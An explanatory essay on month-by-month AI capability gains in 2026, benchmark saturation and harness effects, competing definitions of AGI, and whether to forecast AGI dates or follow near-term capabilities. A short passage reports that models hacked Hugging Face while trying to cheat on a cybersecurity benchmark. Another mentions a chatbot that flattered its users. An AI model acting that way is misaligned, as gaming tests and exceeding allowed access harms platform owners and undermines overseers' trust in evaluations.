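# Month-by-month progress in AI capabilities and the debate over AGI timelines

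## What counts as progress, and what a timeline is

Artificial intelligence (AI) models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, have been improving for years, and developers now release new ones every few weeks. Hardly anyone who follows the field disputes this, but people disagree about which question to ask next. Among those who accept that models became much better during 2026, some ask what the next release will do, for instance whether it will finish a week-long programming job without help. Others ask in which year artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is a disputed term, but it means roughly AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans can.

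On September 3, 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Someone interested in the next release would look at what Astra can do. According to OpenAI, it can lay out a printed circuit board, build a 3D city scene and draft a tax return from a wage form. Someone interested in when AGI will arrive would want to know whether Brockman was right. He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

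### Capabilities and how people measure them

A capability is something an AI system can do when someone tests it, which is separate from how widely people use the system and how it tends to behave. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, defines capabilities by what a system accomplishes, regardless of how it does so, and treats the system's propensities, such as its willingness to take risks, as something to evaluate separately. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date.

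To compare models, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize foundation, is a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. A model's score can depend on the harness, the software that connects it to a task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the gap to how the two harnesses handle the model's earlier work. The standard one carries forward only what the model writes in its notes, while the other also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

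Which of the two numbers represents Astra's capability depends on whether its tools count as part of it. Burnell and colleagues would evaluate the whole system, since developers often do not disclose the parts and people use them together anyway. They concede that this is odd, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. The choice matters most when comparing two models. At Astra's launch, many reports compared its 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected the outlet's own coverage by pointing out that Sol had used the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, so the fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large jump for two months.

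Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that the best models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ten entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with the same score, 98.5%, on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest test in the series. ARC-AGI-3 saturated within months. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, and in November 2026 GPT-6.2 scored 100%. Partly for this reason, researchers also track measures with no fixed ceiling, such as the time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time) and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

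### How models improve, and why progress comes in releases

The oldest way to improve a model is a larger training run. A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, and with more data and computing power it generally predicts better and gains more abilities. OpenAI trained Astra in its largest run so far, on more than 100,000 specialised chips at a site in Texas. After this initial training, developers apply reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, which are tasks whose results a program can check quickly, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. The model attempts each task many times, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely.

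The remaining way is to spend more computation on each answer. Reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024, work through a problem at length before they reply. On ARC-AGI-3, with the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort, 38.6% at medium and 62.7% at maximum, although it scored 35.2% with the effort setting at "none". More thinking does not always cost more overall, since the whole test cost about $48,000 at medium effort and $26,000 at maximum. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, describes this use of extra computation as widespread among developers. According to extracts in a blog post, *AI Safety* (2026), the report also finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

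Larger runs and reinforcement learning both change the model itself, so users don't see the change until the developer has trained, tested and released the model. Developers sometimes delay that release. OpenAI, for example, held Astra back to add safety tests after determining that the model's hacking abilities might reach the company's "critical" level. After release, a model does not keep learning from its work as an employee does. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-5, OpenAI's main model that year, a score of zero for storing new long-term memories. A model's abilities therefore stay roughly level until its successor arrives, unless a better harness or a higher effort setting improves them.

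ARC Prize's list of results shows progress coming in steps. It has 38 entries between June 9 and November 20, 2026, many of them for small or cheap models, but the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose on only four dates. It reached 7.78% on July 9, 30.16% on July 24, 99.95% at the start of September and 100% on November 17. At the end of August, the record had not changed for five weeks. A few days later it had more than tripled, though some of that gain came from the new harness. Progress inside the companies may well be smoother, but outsiders mostly see the releases.

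### What people mean by AGI

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, and Shane Legg, later a founder of DeepMind, coined it again independently in 2001, as Burnell and colleagues recount. The word "general" distinguished it from the AI systems of the time, which each did one thing, such as playing chess or filtering spam. One early test required a machine to walk into a stranger's house and make coffee. The cognitive scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that when robots proved slow to improve, common definitions dropped physical tasks and came to cover what a person can do at a computer. More recently, some definitions have narrowed again, to most "economically valuable" tasks, according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence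 remains murky*.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in terms of economic value, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hendrycks and colleagues use a psychological standard, under which AGI must match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, adapt the tests that psychologists use on people, and weight each ability at 10% of a total score. ARC Prize defines AGI in terms of learning, as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

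One system can meet one definition and clearly fail another. In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that the language models of the day were already AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. GPT-4, a leading model of that year, scores 27% on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, observes that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were asking only about generality, so their verdict and the 27% score do not conflict on any fact about GPT-4.

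Astra is harder to classify. It beat people on ARC-AGI-3's measure of learning efficiency, using fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize nevertheless wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. It seems nobody can tell whether Astra meets the definition in OpenAI's charter, because there is no agreed list of economically valuable work and the charter doesn't say whether physical work counts. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) checked Astra against a long list of proposed tests and found that none was generally accepted. The results it collected range from 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, to 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of AI agents.

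OpenAI had a practical reason to want a firmer definition of AGI, since its partnership agreement gave Microsoft rights to its technology only until AGI was reached. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how that clause changed. According to press reports from 2024, the two companies had agreed to define AGI as systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 they gave an independent panel of experts the job of verifying AGI, and in April 2026 they appear to have dropped the clause. By September, Brockman was calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

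The differences between definitions of AGI mattered less when all of them were far from being met. If AI had advanced evenly, from the level of a schoolchild to that of a graduate, it might have met them all at about the same time. The policy researcher Helen Toner argues in a 2026 essay that this is no longer possible because AI's abilities are uneven, or "jagged". Today's best systems meet some people's definitions but fall well short of others', so the definitions could be met at very different times. Toner would drop the term "AGI" altogether.

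Transformative AI means AI of any design whose effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. A system could have that effect while lacking some ordinary human ability. Having every human ability would not guarantee the effect, because the system might, for example, cost too much to run. Hendrycks and colleagues also distinguish AGI from AI that can do all AI research by itself and from AI that makes human labour obsolete, and they note that strategically important kinds of AI may come before or after AGI.

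### What a timeline is

A timeline is a forecast of when a stated AI milestone will be reached. It is best given as a probability distribution, since a single year leaves out most of what the forecaster believes. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, 50% by 2035 and 80% by 2060. A headline would probably report this as "AGI in 2035", which omits both the 10% chance that it comes by 2028 and the 20% chance that it comes after 2060 or never.

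Two forecasters could expect exactly the same systems in the same years and still publish AGI dates a decade apart, because one uses the charter's definition and the other uses ARC Prize's. A forecast date is therefore very hard to check unless the forecaster also defines AGI.

### Three claims that people run together

Much of the argument about AI progress mixes up three claims:

1. Capabilities are rising now.
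2. They will keep rising at this pace.
3. AI will cross a named threshold by a named date.

There is strong evidence, including the ARC-AGI-3 scores, that capabilities are rising now, but it doesn't show that the pace will last. Each larger training run needs more chips, electricity and money, and developers could run short of any of them. Reinforcement learning needs tasks that a program can check, and much valuable work can't be checked that way. Developers may find ways around these limits, as they have before, but a prediction that they will needs its own evidence.

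Even a steady pace would not settle the date, as the scores of Hendrycks and colleagues show. GPT-4, released in 2023, scores 27%, and GPT-5, released about two and a half years later in 2025, scores 57%. A straight line through the two points reaches 100%, which is AGI on this definition, around the start of 2029. But the abilities that make up the total did not improve evenly. GPT-5 already had the maximum 10 points each for reading and writing and for mathematics, so neither score can rise further. The scores for speed and memory retrieval did not change between the two models, and the score for storing new memories stayed at zero. The total could keep rising at the same rate up to 90% with that last score still at zero, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that such a system would suffer from a form of amnesia. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-5, so the 2029 date is not a forecast,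 but the same problem affects any attempt to predict a date from an average.

Even if progress slowed, AI could still cross an undemanding threshold for AGI by the forecast date. And if AGI didn't arrive in the year a forecaster named, that would not mean capabilities had stopped rising.

People in this debate disagree about which of these questions deserves attention. Some would track what models can do now and are likely to do over the next several months, because tests can soon show whose predictions were right. Others think it is worth forecasting when AGI or transformative AI will arrive, however uncertain the answer, because governments and companies need years to prepare. Still others would track adoption, the spread of AI into regular use by people and organisations, because they think a capability changes little until people use it.

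## The case for following near-term capabilities

People who follow near-term capabilities may well expect AI to match humans at nearly everything one day, but they think the next several months deserve more attention than the date of AGI. The case for this view has five premises, which come from different people, and someone can reject one and keep the rest.

### AGI is too vague to date

Toner describes "AGI" as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas and would drop the term because AI's uneven abilities meet some definitions and not others. In April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, serious people announced that AGI had arrived, while others still put it a decade or more away. Toner skipped AGI timelines in her talk *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* because she found them "not as productive" as other debates.

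Toner's essay distinguishes two things that people use the term for. Some only want to say that AI still has a long way to go, and they can say exactly that. Others predict that the world will change abruptly once AGI arrives. Toner asks them to name the milestone that would cause the change, and offers four:

- Fully automated AI research and development, which could lead to an intelligence explosion, with AI systems building better AI systems ever faster.
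- AI as adaptable as humans, which could lead to massive and permanent job loss.
- Self-sufficient AI, which would no longer need people to supply energy or chips and could therefore do without them.
- AI that is conscious or has moral status for some other reason, which should change how people treat it.

These developments could arrive years apart, and evidence about one may have little bearing on another. A coding benchmark, for example, is relevant to automated AI research but hardly at all to consciousness.

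A forecaster could accept all this and ask about a specific milestone instead. "When will AI do all AI research without human help?" is a better question than "When will AGI arrive?", and its answer is still a date. Toner could reply that answering it depends on studying particular capabilities, since the evidence is mostly how well current models write code, run experiments and choose what to try next. I think that is right, but it doesn't rule out forecasting dates.

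### Progress is gradual

In July 2025, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that "AGI" and "superintelligence" were "totally meaningless" terms. He said the exponential progress was real, with a better model arriving "every few months" because developers keep adding computing power, data and new kinds of training (The Singju Post, 2025). On this view, AI improves gradually and no particular date marks the arrival of AGI.

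Amodei's main example was SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems. Scores had risen from about 3% to between 72% and 80% in roughly 18 months, and each of Anthropic's last four or five models had been substantially better at coding than the one before. Outside data also show frequent improvement. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that tracks AI, GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year from March 2023. As of July 2026, no later model had led for much more than three months.

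Amodei had a commercial interest in saying this, because Anthropic gains if customers and investors expect every model to beat the last. The company had raised almost $20 billion, and by his account its revenue had grown from $1 billion to more than $4 billion in half a year. Nvidia, the chipmaker, suggested a different motive. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025), it criticised "lobbying for regulatory capture", meaning a push for rules that would favour some companies over others. Amodei called the idea that he wants to control the industry an "outrageous lie". His claim about frequent improvement doesn't rest on his word alone, since Epoch AI's index supports it.

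Amodei also gives dates. In the same interview, he put a 20% to 25% chance on models ceasing to improve at some point in the next two years, by July 2027. So far they have kept improving. His own arithmetic also shows why dates can be useful. If something doubles every six months, then two years before it reaches a given level, it is only a sixteenth of the way there. Someone who looked only at the current level would think the goal was remote. Seeing that it is two years away requires extrapolating the trend, which amounts to forecasting a date.

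A more serious difficulty is that gradual progress can have sudden effects. Suppose AI takes over 90% of the work in a research project and does it almost instantly, while people do the remaining 10% at their usual speed. The project then runs at most ten times faster. At 99% it runs at most a hundred times faster, and at 100% people no longer limit its speed. A small improvement in the model could therefore have a huge effect on the world if it automates the last 1% of the work. Someone who watches trends can reply that the human share would shrink visibly beforehand, whereas forecasting a date depends on guessing which step people will give up last. But this warning helps only if the remaining human share takes longer to disappear than governments and companies need to react.

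Amodei describes models rising from the level of a smart high school student to that of a college student and then a PhD, which also seems to conflict with Toner's point about uneven abilities. They can both be right if each ability improves gradually but some are far ahead of others.

### Harms and benefits come with particular capabilities

If abilities arrive at different times, their consequences will too. *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an essay in the AI policy publication Transformer, gives several examples. A malicious expert who wanted to make a biological weapon would need a model that was strong in biology, but it could be mediocre at everything else. Models good at languages have already upended the job market for translators. GPT-4o, a chatbot model that flattered its users, may have contributed to several suicides. The essay predicts that the first society-wide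 harms will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and unimpressive in others.

The essay borrows a phrase from Toner, who would rather discuss "timelines till things get crazy" than timelines to AGI. "Crazy" is no better defined than "AGI", but it directs attention to effects, and people can choose a measure for each. In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner argues that the order in which capabilities arrive matters as much as where they end up. For example, she cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude ran a small office shop. It chose products, set prices and made sales, but passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15 and gave customers a payment address it had made up. If AI stays this uneven, Toner says, people should push defensive uses such as cyberdefence now rather than wait for AI to become good at everything.

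### An example: software vulnerabilities in 2026

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could exploit. Companies and researchers publish the ones they find in a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find vulnerabilities by itself. Anthropic gave trusted partners access so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar models. The table shows monthly counts from Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026).

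| Month in 2026 | Published vulnerabilities | Of these, rated high or critical |
|---|---:|---:|
| January | 4,275 | 2,035 |
| March | 5,923 | 2,926 |
| May | 6,824 | 3,247 |
| July | 9,756 | 5,421 |
| September | 14,922 | 7,748 |
| November | 17,223 | 7,995 |

From January to November the catalogue gained 106,057 entries, compared with 47,801 in all of 2025. Serious flaws made up roughly half of the entries throughout, so the increase was not limited to trivial bugs.

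AI probably caused most of the rise in reported software vulnerabilities. A researcher at the security company VulnCheck told The Register that AI-assisted searching drives "a majority of what we're seeing" (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). VulnCheck credits Anthropic's programme with only 442 entries, about 0.5% of the year's total, and the rest came from many companies and researchers. Other causes contributed too. Epoch AI (2026) warns that some of the rise may reflect greater interest in looking for bugs. Forecasters at the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a non-profit, also pointed to changes in reporting, including a 449% rise in security advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub (SecurityBrief, 2026).

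Finding a flaw helps the public only once someone fixes it. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects, and it knew of fixes for 629, or about one in eight. The company's models had found many more possible flaws, but people have to check most of them first, which limits how quickly the company can report them.

The harm is harder to measure. In July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was so far helping the people who look for flaws more than the people who exploit them. By November, VulnCheck's figure for the share of all vulnerabilities exploited, however they were found, was steady at about 1.4%, but the same share of twice as many flaws means about twice as many exploited ones. Google's researchers, who count far fewer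 cases, also found an increase, with 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August against 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. The security journalist James Wilson objects to raw bug counts because some bugs are much easier to exploit than others (Wilson (2026), in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*).

None of this required AGI. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month as the Mythos announcement and described it as capable of advanced cybersecurity work, yet it scored below 1% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. In early 2026, a software company would have gained far more from knowing that the next models would find flaws faster than its staff could fix them than from knowing the year AGI will arrive. The example also shows that a capability's effects depend on other factors, in this case how quickly maintainers and attackers act. Arvind Narayanan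 and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, see such facts as a reason to watch adoption instead of capabilities.

The Transformer essay concedes that some risks, such as humans losing control of AI, depend on AGI. If that is the worst thing AI could do, the date of AGI matters. But a lesser loss of control has already happened without AGI. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. The models did this with particular abilities that people could test for beforehand. A permanent loss of control would probably take more, perhaps including the self-sufficiency on Toner's list, so the date of AGI still matters somewhat for that risk.

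### People can check near-term claims within months

In February 2026, FIRST forecast that the catalogue would gain a median of 59,427 vulnerabilities during the year, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673 (Infosecurity Magazine, *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*, 2026). By the end of April the count was 46.3% above the projection, and in June FIRST raised its forecast to about 66,000. By Epoch AI's count, the total passed the revised forecast in September. At November's pace, it will also pass the top of the original interval before the end of December.

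The forecast and its correction were both badly wrong, but anyone could see the first error within three months and the second within another three. Epoch AI also had to correct a figure. In July it wrote that major organisations had disclosed more than 3.5 times as many serious vulnerabilities in June as in any month before Mythos. After changes to the underlying records, it raised the pre-Mythos monthly high from about 440 to about 490 and now gives the multiple as "more than 3×".

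People soon find out whether a near-term forecast was right, though this doesn't mean such forecasts are usually accurate. Someone who says in 2026 that AGI will arrive in 2035 may have to wait nine years to find out, and by then the people who relied on the forecast will have made their decisions. A forecaster who makes claims about the next release can be wrong several times a year and learn from each mistake.

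The easiest things to check may not be the most important. Counting published vulnerabilities is much easier than measuring the damage from attacks, and a model's next benchmark score may be a poor guide to what AI will do to employment. A government that looks only six months ahead will also be late with anything that takes five years to build or to pass into law. Still, a record of short-range forecasts at least shows whose methods have worked, which helps readers judge the same people's longer-range forecasts. Forecasters of AGI can build such a record too, if they say what they expect to see along the way.

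### Most useful actions do not depend on the date

Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, made this argument in July 2022 in *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated*. He gave six reasons for thinking that work on timelines had reached diminishing returns, though he did not want all of it to stop.

Brundage's first reason was that timeline research had already achieved much of its purpose. Part of the aim was to show that AGI was reasonable to take seriously, and by 2022 surveys of AI researchers, statements from leading scientists and official government reports had done that. His second reason was that people who were still unpersuaded were unlikely to change their minds after seeing slightly more of the same. He didn't think that mattered much, since governments often make policy without a consensus.

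His third reason was that even a persuasive forecast may not tell anyone what to do. He drew on David Collingridge's dilemma about controlling technology. People can easily change a technology early on, when they don't know enough about its effects, but by the time they know the effects, it has become hard to change. Collingridge recommended proceeding in steps and preferring reversible measures. Brundage's experience made him doubt that forecasting could resolve the dilemma by providing the information early. He and his colleagues had been confident, correctly, that AI would get much better at producing language and images between 2020 and 2022, but this didn't help them prepare very much. They still had to analyse each system when it appeared, discover risks that nobody could have anticipated, and coordinate with other organisations.

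Brundage's fourth and central reason was that the right actions are mostly the same within a reasonable range of timelines. He accepted that people should act differently if AGI is one year away than if it is a hundred years away. Companies should assess the risks of their systems more rigorously and coordinate on safety. Governments should hire competent people and start on serious regulation. Researchers should do basic safety work. All of this is worth doing as quickly as possible on any timeline, and much of it also helps with existing AI.

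Brundage considered his last two reasons the weakest. In about a decade of work on AI policy, he had seen few cases in which a more confident timeline would have helped much. He also worried that effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good possible, would damage their reputation if they spent too much time on speculation.

The fourth reason is open to counterexamples. A technology that takes 30 years to pay off is a poor investment if AI is likely to transform the world in 20. Spending on a precaution should also rise with the chance that people will need it soon. Brundage acknowledged that timelines could affect careers, since someone who expects AGI soon might use the influence they already have, while someone who expects it later might build skills first. He said realistic examples of timelines leading to substantially different policies would sway him, and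 he later changed his mind about the value of forecasting. His argument seems strongest for work that brings benefits quickly, such as better safety tests, and weakest for large investments that take a long time to produce results.

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, went further in 2025, arguing that a plan that has to change with every new forecast is too fragile to be worth pursuing and that people should choose one that works across a wide range of dates. She had seen people give up promising projects that might not peak until 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which were usually worse. She thought one of their mistakes was treating the median date of a forecast as a deadline. Someone whose median for AGI is 2029 believes there is an even chance that it comes later or never, in which case the project reaches its peak. Even if AGI comes sooner, the work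 done before then still has value.

Elmore's own proposal, an indefinite pause in the development of frontier models, fits this standard well because she believes the risk of catastrophe has been too high for at least two years, and no new forecast would change her conclusion. People who don't share that belief may need to know more about timing before they support something so costly. Elmore grants that other policies are less robust than a pause and that a careful estimate of timelines can be worth making, but she objects to constant updating.

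### Which premises support watching trends

Two of the premises are reasons not to argue over dates, but they don't support following near-term capabilities. If "AGI" is too vague to forecast, that doesn't make the next benchmark score worth anyone's time. And if the most useful work is the same on any timeline, the people doing it can mostly ignore new models as well as new forecasts. Elmore makes this point too when she gives, as an example of a fragile strategy, one that changes every time a more capable model comes out.

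The premise about particular capabilities gives the strongest positive reason to watch trends, because people can use it to decide what to look for. A software maintainer should follow how well models find bugs, and a translator should follow how well they translate. Both have a reason to trust what they learn, because they can check claims within months. Gradual progress helps only while it lasts, since the last few releases are a poor guide to the next one if the pace is about to change.

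Part of Brundage's essay also gives a reason to watch trends, even though he wrote it to argue against timelines. A government that follows Collingridge's advice and governs AI in reversible steps has to know when to take the next step, so someone has to keep testing the current models.

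## The case for forecasting dates

Brundage had argued that timeline research was overrated, but two years later, in October 2024, he wrote in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that he had changed his mind. He still thought many of the right policies were fairly independent of the exact date, but he had come to believe that most policymakers won't act unless a situation seems urgent to them. If it is urgent, he argued, someone has to explain why in a way they find credible.

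He compared AI to COVID-19. Experts had warned for years that governments should prepare for a pandemic, and the same preparations made sense whether it came in 2020 or 2035. The reasoning in his 2022 essay implies that nobody needed to predict the date. But many governments were unprepared, presumably because something else always seemed more pressing.

Brundage tried to create the urgency himself that December by publishing *Time's Up for AI Policy* on the day OpenAI announced o3, an early reasoning model. He wrote that AI better than humans in nearly every cognitive domain was almost certain to arrive within a few years. He wanted comprehensive AI regulation in the United States by the end of 2025, along with far more technical expertise in government. No comprehensive federal law passed by that deadline. He had written in October, two months before the essay, that policy might still move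 slowly even if forecasting became very rigorous.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei recalled how hard it had been to persuade most policymakers to regulate AI while it still looked like an ordinary consumer technology. He said they became more open to it after Claude Mythos Preview demonstrated what AI could do to cybersecurity. This counts against Brundage's hope that forecasts can create urgency, but it also shows the drawback of waiting for a demonstration, since Amodei thought the first government actions were at least a year behind the technology.

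Using forecasts to create urgency can also do harm. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that most people who hear a named year treat it as the date when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) recommends giving a wide range of dates instead, since a forecaster who names one year may lose credibility when it passes. A forecast of imminent AGI may also lead investors who care little about safety to put more money into the race to build it.

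### How much to spend, and how soon

Brundage's second thoughts are about persuasion. Other arguments for forecasting apply even to people who already take AGI seriously and only need to decide how to use limited money and time.

Suppose a safety programme will be useful only if AGI arrives within ten years. If the chance of that doubles, so does the programme's expected benefit, and funders can justify paying up to twice as much for it. A commenter made this argument to Brundage in 2022, noting that philanthropists had to choose between AI projects and expensive protection against pandemics. Brundage replied that if he were rewriting his essay, he would probably mention very large investments, such as funding an AI company, as a counterexample.

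Some researchers have tried to calculate how fast AI safety funders should spend. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a funder who can invest money and spend it later on research or influence. It tentatively concludes that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%, when the actual rate was at most 3%. Another model, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, also supports faster spending when AGI is near, but never more than 5% a year. Because the recommended amounts differ so widely, a funder who knew exactly when AGI would arrive would still have to choose a model.

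Cook (2022), *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, also estimates the value of a better forecast. A funder who was nearly certain of medium timelines gets 40% more value by changing the spending plan after learning that timelines are short. Correcting the opposite mistake gains 20%. But small changes of opinion hardly affect the best plan, especially for a funder who began by thinking short and medium timelines about equally likely. The calculation therefore supports finding out roughly when AGI will arrive, but gives little reason to revise the estimate every month.

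The possibility that AGI arrives first also reduces the expected value of slow projects. If there is an even chance that AGI arrives within 20 years, and the chance is the same every year, a technology that takes 30 years to pay off has about a 35% chance of doing so before AGI. The same reasoning can also show that a project is still worth doing. Ord used to think there wasn't time to write another book, which would take about five years to have much effect. But he gave transformative AI only a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time, so the book kept 80% of its expected value.

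### Research agendas and careers

An AI safety researcher who replied to Brundage in 2022 agreed that better timelines would do little to persuade policymakers, but wanted them to help choose what to work on. With five years left, this researcher would scale up the most promising existing methods, despite their flaws. With ten, it would make sense to look for new concepts that others could scale up later, and with 20, to train people and build the field. The difference between five and ten years mattered a great deal, much more than the difference between 20 and 25.

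Timelines also affect which AI systems researchers should study. If AGI is a few years away, developers will probably build it with methods like today's, and experiments on current models will be relevant. If it is decades away, developers may have replaced those methods by then, so researchers have more reason to work on theory that would apply to many kinds of system.

Timelines matter for political work because they affect who will be in office when the most important decisions about AI come. A reply to Elmore's essay against constant updating made this point about the United States. If those decisions come before January 2029, the current administration will make them, and people who want to influence them need to know how to talk to Republicans. On longer timelines, Democrats may be just as important.

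An essay in the newsletter Multiplier shows how much the method of calculation can matter. In its example, someone is deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make them 40% more effective in each year from 2029 to 2036 and have no effect after that. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, seven years of ordinary work without the degree equal five years of work that is 40% better with it.

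The essay then replaces the single date with a spread of dates for the decisions that will matter most. It places 15% of their importance before 2029, 45% between 2029 and 2036, and the rest later. Studying now gives up the 15 points before 2029 but adds 40% of the 45 points between 2029 and 2036, or 18 points, so getting the degree is the better choice.

Finally, the essay adjusts for leverage, or how much difference one person's work makes. It assumes that work has three times as much leverage if the decisions come before 2029, because few people are working on the problem and it is clearer which companies and politicians matter. With this adjustment, delaying work gives up 44 points to gain about 17, so the student should start at once. The essay says these leverage figures may be "totally wrong". In this example, the leverage assumption changes the answer more than switching from a single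 date to a range does.

Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) disputes that assumption for some kinds of work. If AGI is further off, there is time to train researchers, start organisations and understand the problem better. The note concludes that people who can already do useful safety work probably have the most influence if AI research is fully automated soon, whereas funders may achieve more on somewhat longer timelines, when there are more good projects to fund. Outreach to students and support for junior politicians both do better if automation comes in 2035 or 2045 than in 2027.

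### Buying computing power for 2027

A company buying computing power needs a more precise forecast than a safety researcher does. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic wasn't buying far more computing power, given how soon Amodei expected AI to match a country of geniuses.

Amodei answered that data centres take a year or two to build, so Anthropic had to decide in early 2026 how much computing it would need in 2027. Its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and had reached roughly $10 billion a year. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, and Anthropic could commit to spending that much on computing. But if it made that commitment, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy if revenue came to only $800 billion, if revenue grew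 fivefold instead of tenfold, or if the country of geniuses came in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027.

Patel objected that a competitor might buy the extra computing power and gain from it. He also thought that Anthropic's caution would suit someone who expected the big returns to be ten years away. Amodei replied that the industry was roughly tripling its computing power each year, which would bring spending to trillions of dollars a year by 2028 or 2029, in line with his forecast. He had chosen an amount for Anthropic that would pay off if growth was strong, though not the full tenfold, and that would leave the company in trouble only if things went very badly.

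A one-year error could therefore destroy Anthropic, although it would hardly affect the safety policies on Brundage's list. The company has to commit an enormous sum early and can't easily take it back. Even so, Amodei chose a plan that works across a range of dates, much as Elmore recommends. He needed a forecast to decide how wide the range should be. The forecast had to cover more than capabilities, because a company with an excellent model can still go bankrupt if customers are slow to pay for it.

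### When the date changes the choice

A simple calculation shows when dates matter. Suppose there is time for only one of two projects. Project A is worth 10 and takes two years, while project B is worth 30 and takes six. Either is worthless if AGI arrives before it is finished. Let m be the median number of years until AGI, so that AGI has an even chance of arriving within m years. If the yearly risk is constant, the chance that AGI has not yet arrived halves every m years, so after t years it is 2^(−t/m).

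Project B has the higher expected value if 30 × 2^(−6/m) is greater than 10 × 2^(−2/m). Dividing both sides by 10 × 2^(−6/m) leaves 3 > 2^(4/m), which is true when m is more than 4 / log₂(3), or about 2.5 years. If B is worth only 15, the 3 becomes 1.5, and B has the higher expected value only when m is more than about 6.8 years. The table gives the expected values for several medians.

| Median time to AGI | Project A | Project B, if worth 30 | Project B, if worth 15 |
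|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 years | 5.0 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 5 years | 7.6 | 13.1 | 6.5 |
| 10 years | 8.7 | 19.8 | 9.9 |
| 20 years | 9.3 | 24.4 | 12.2 |

If B is worth 30, someone with a median of 5 years and someone with a median of 20 should both choose B, so they don't need to settle their strong disagreement about AI. If B is worth 15, they should make different choices. A mistake near the threshold still loses little. With a median of 5 years, choosing B gives 6.5 instead of 7.6. The loss is larger further from the threshold, and with a median of 2 years, choosing B gives 1.9 instead of 5.0.

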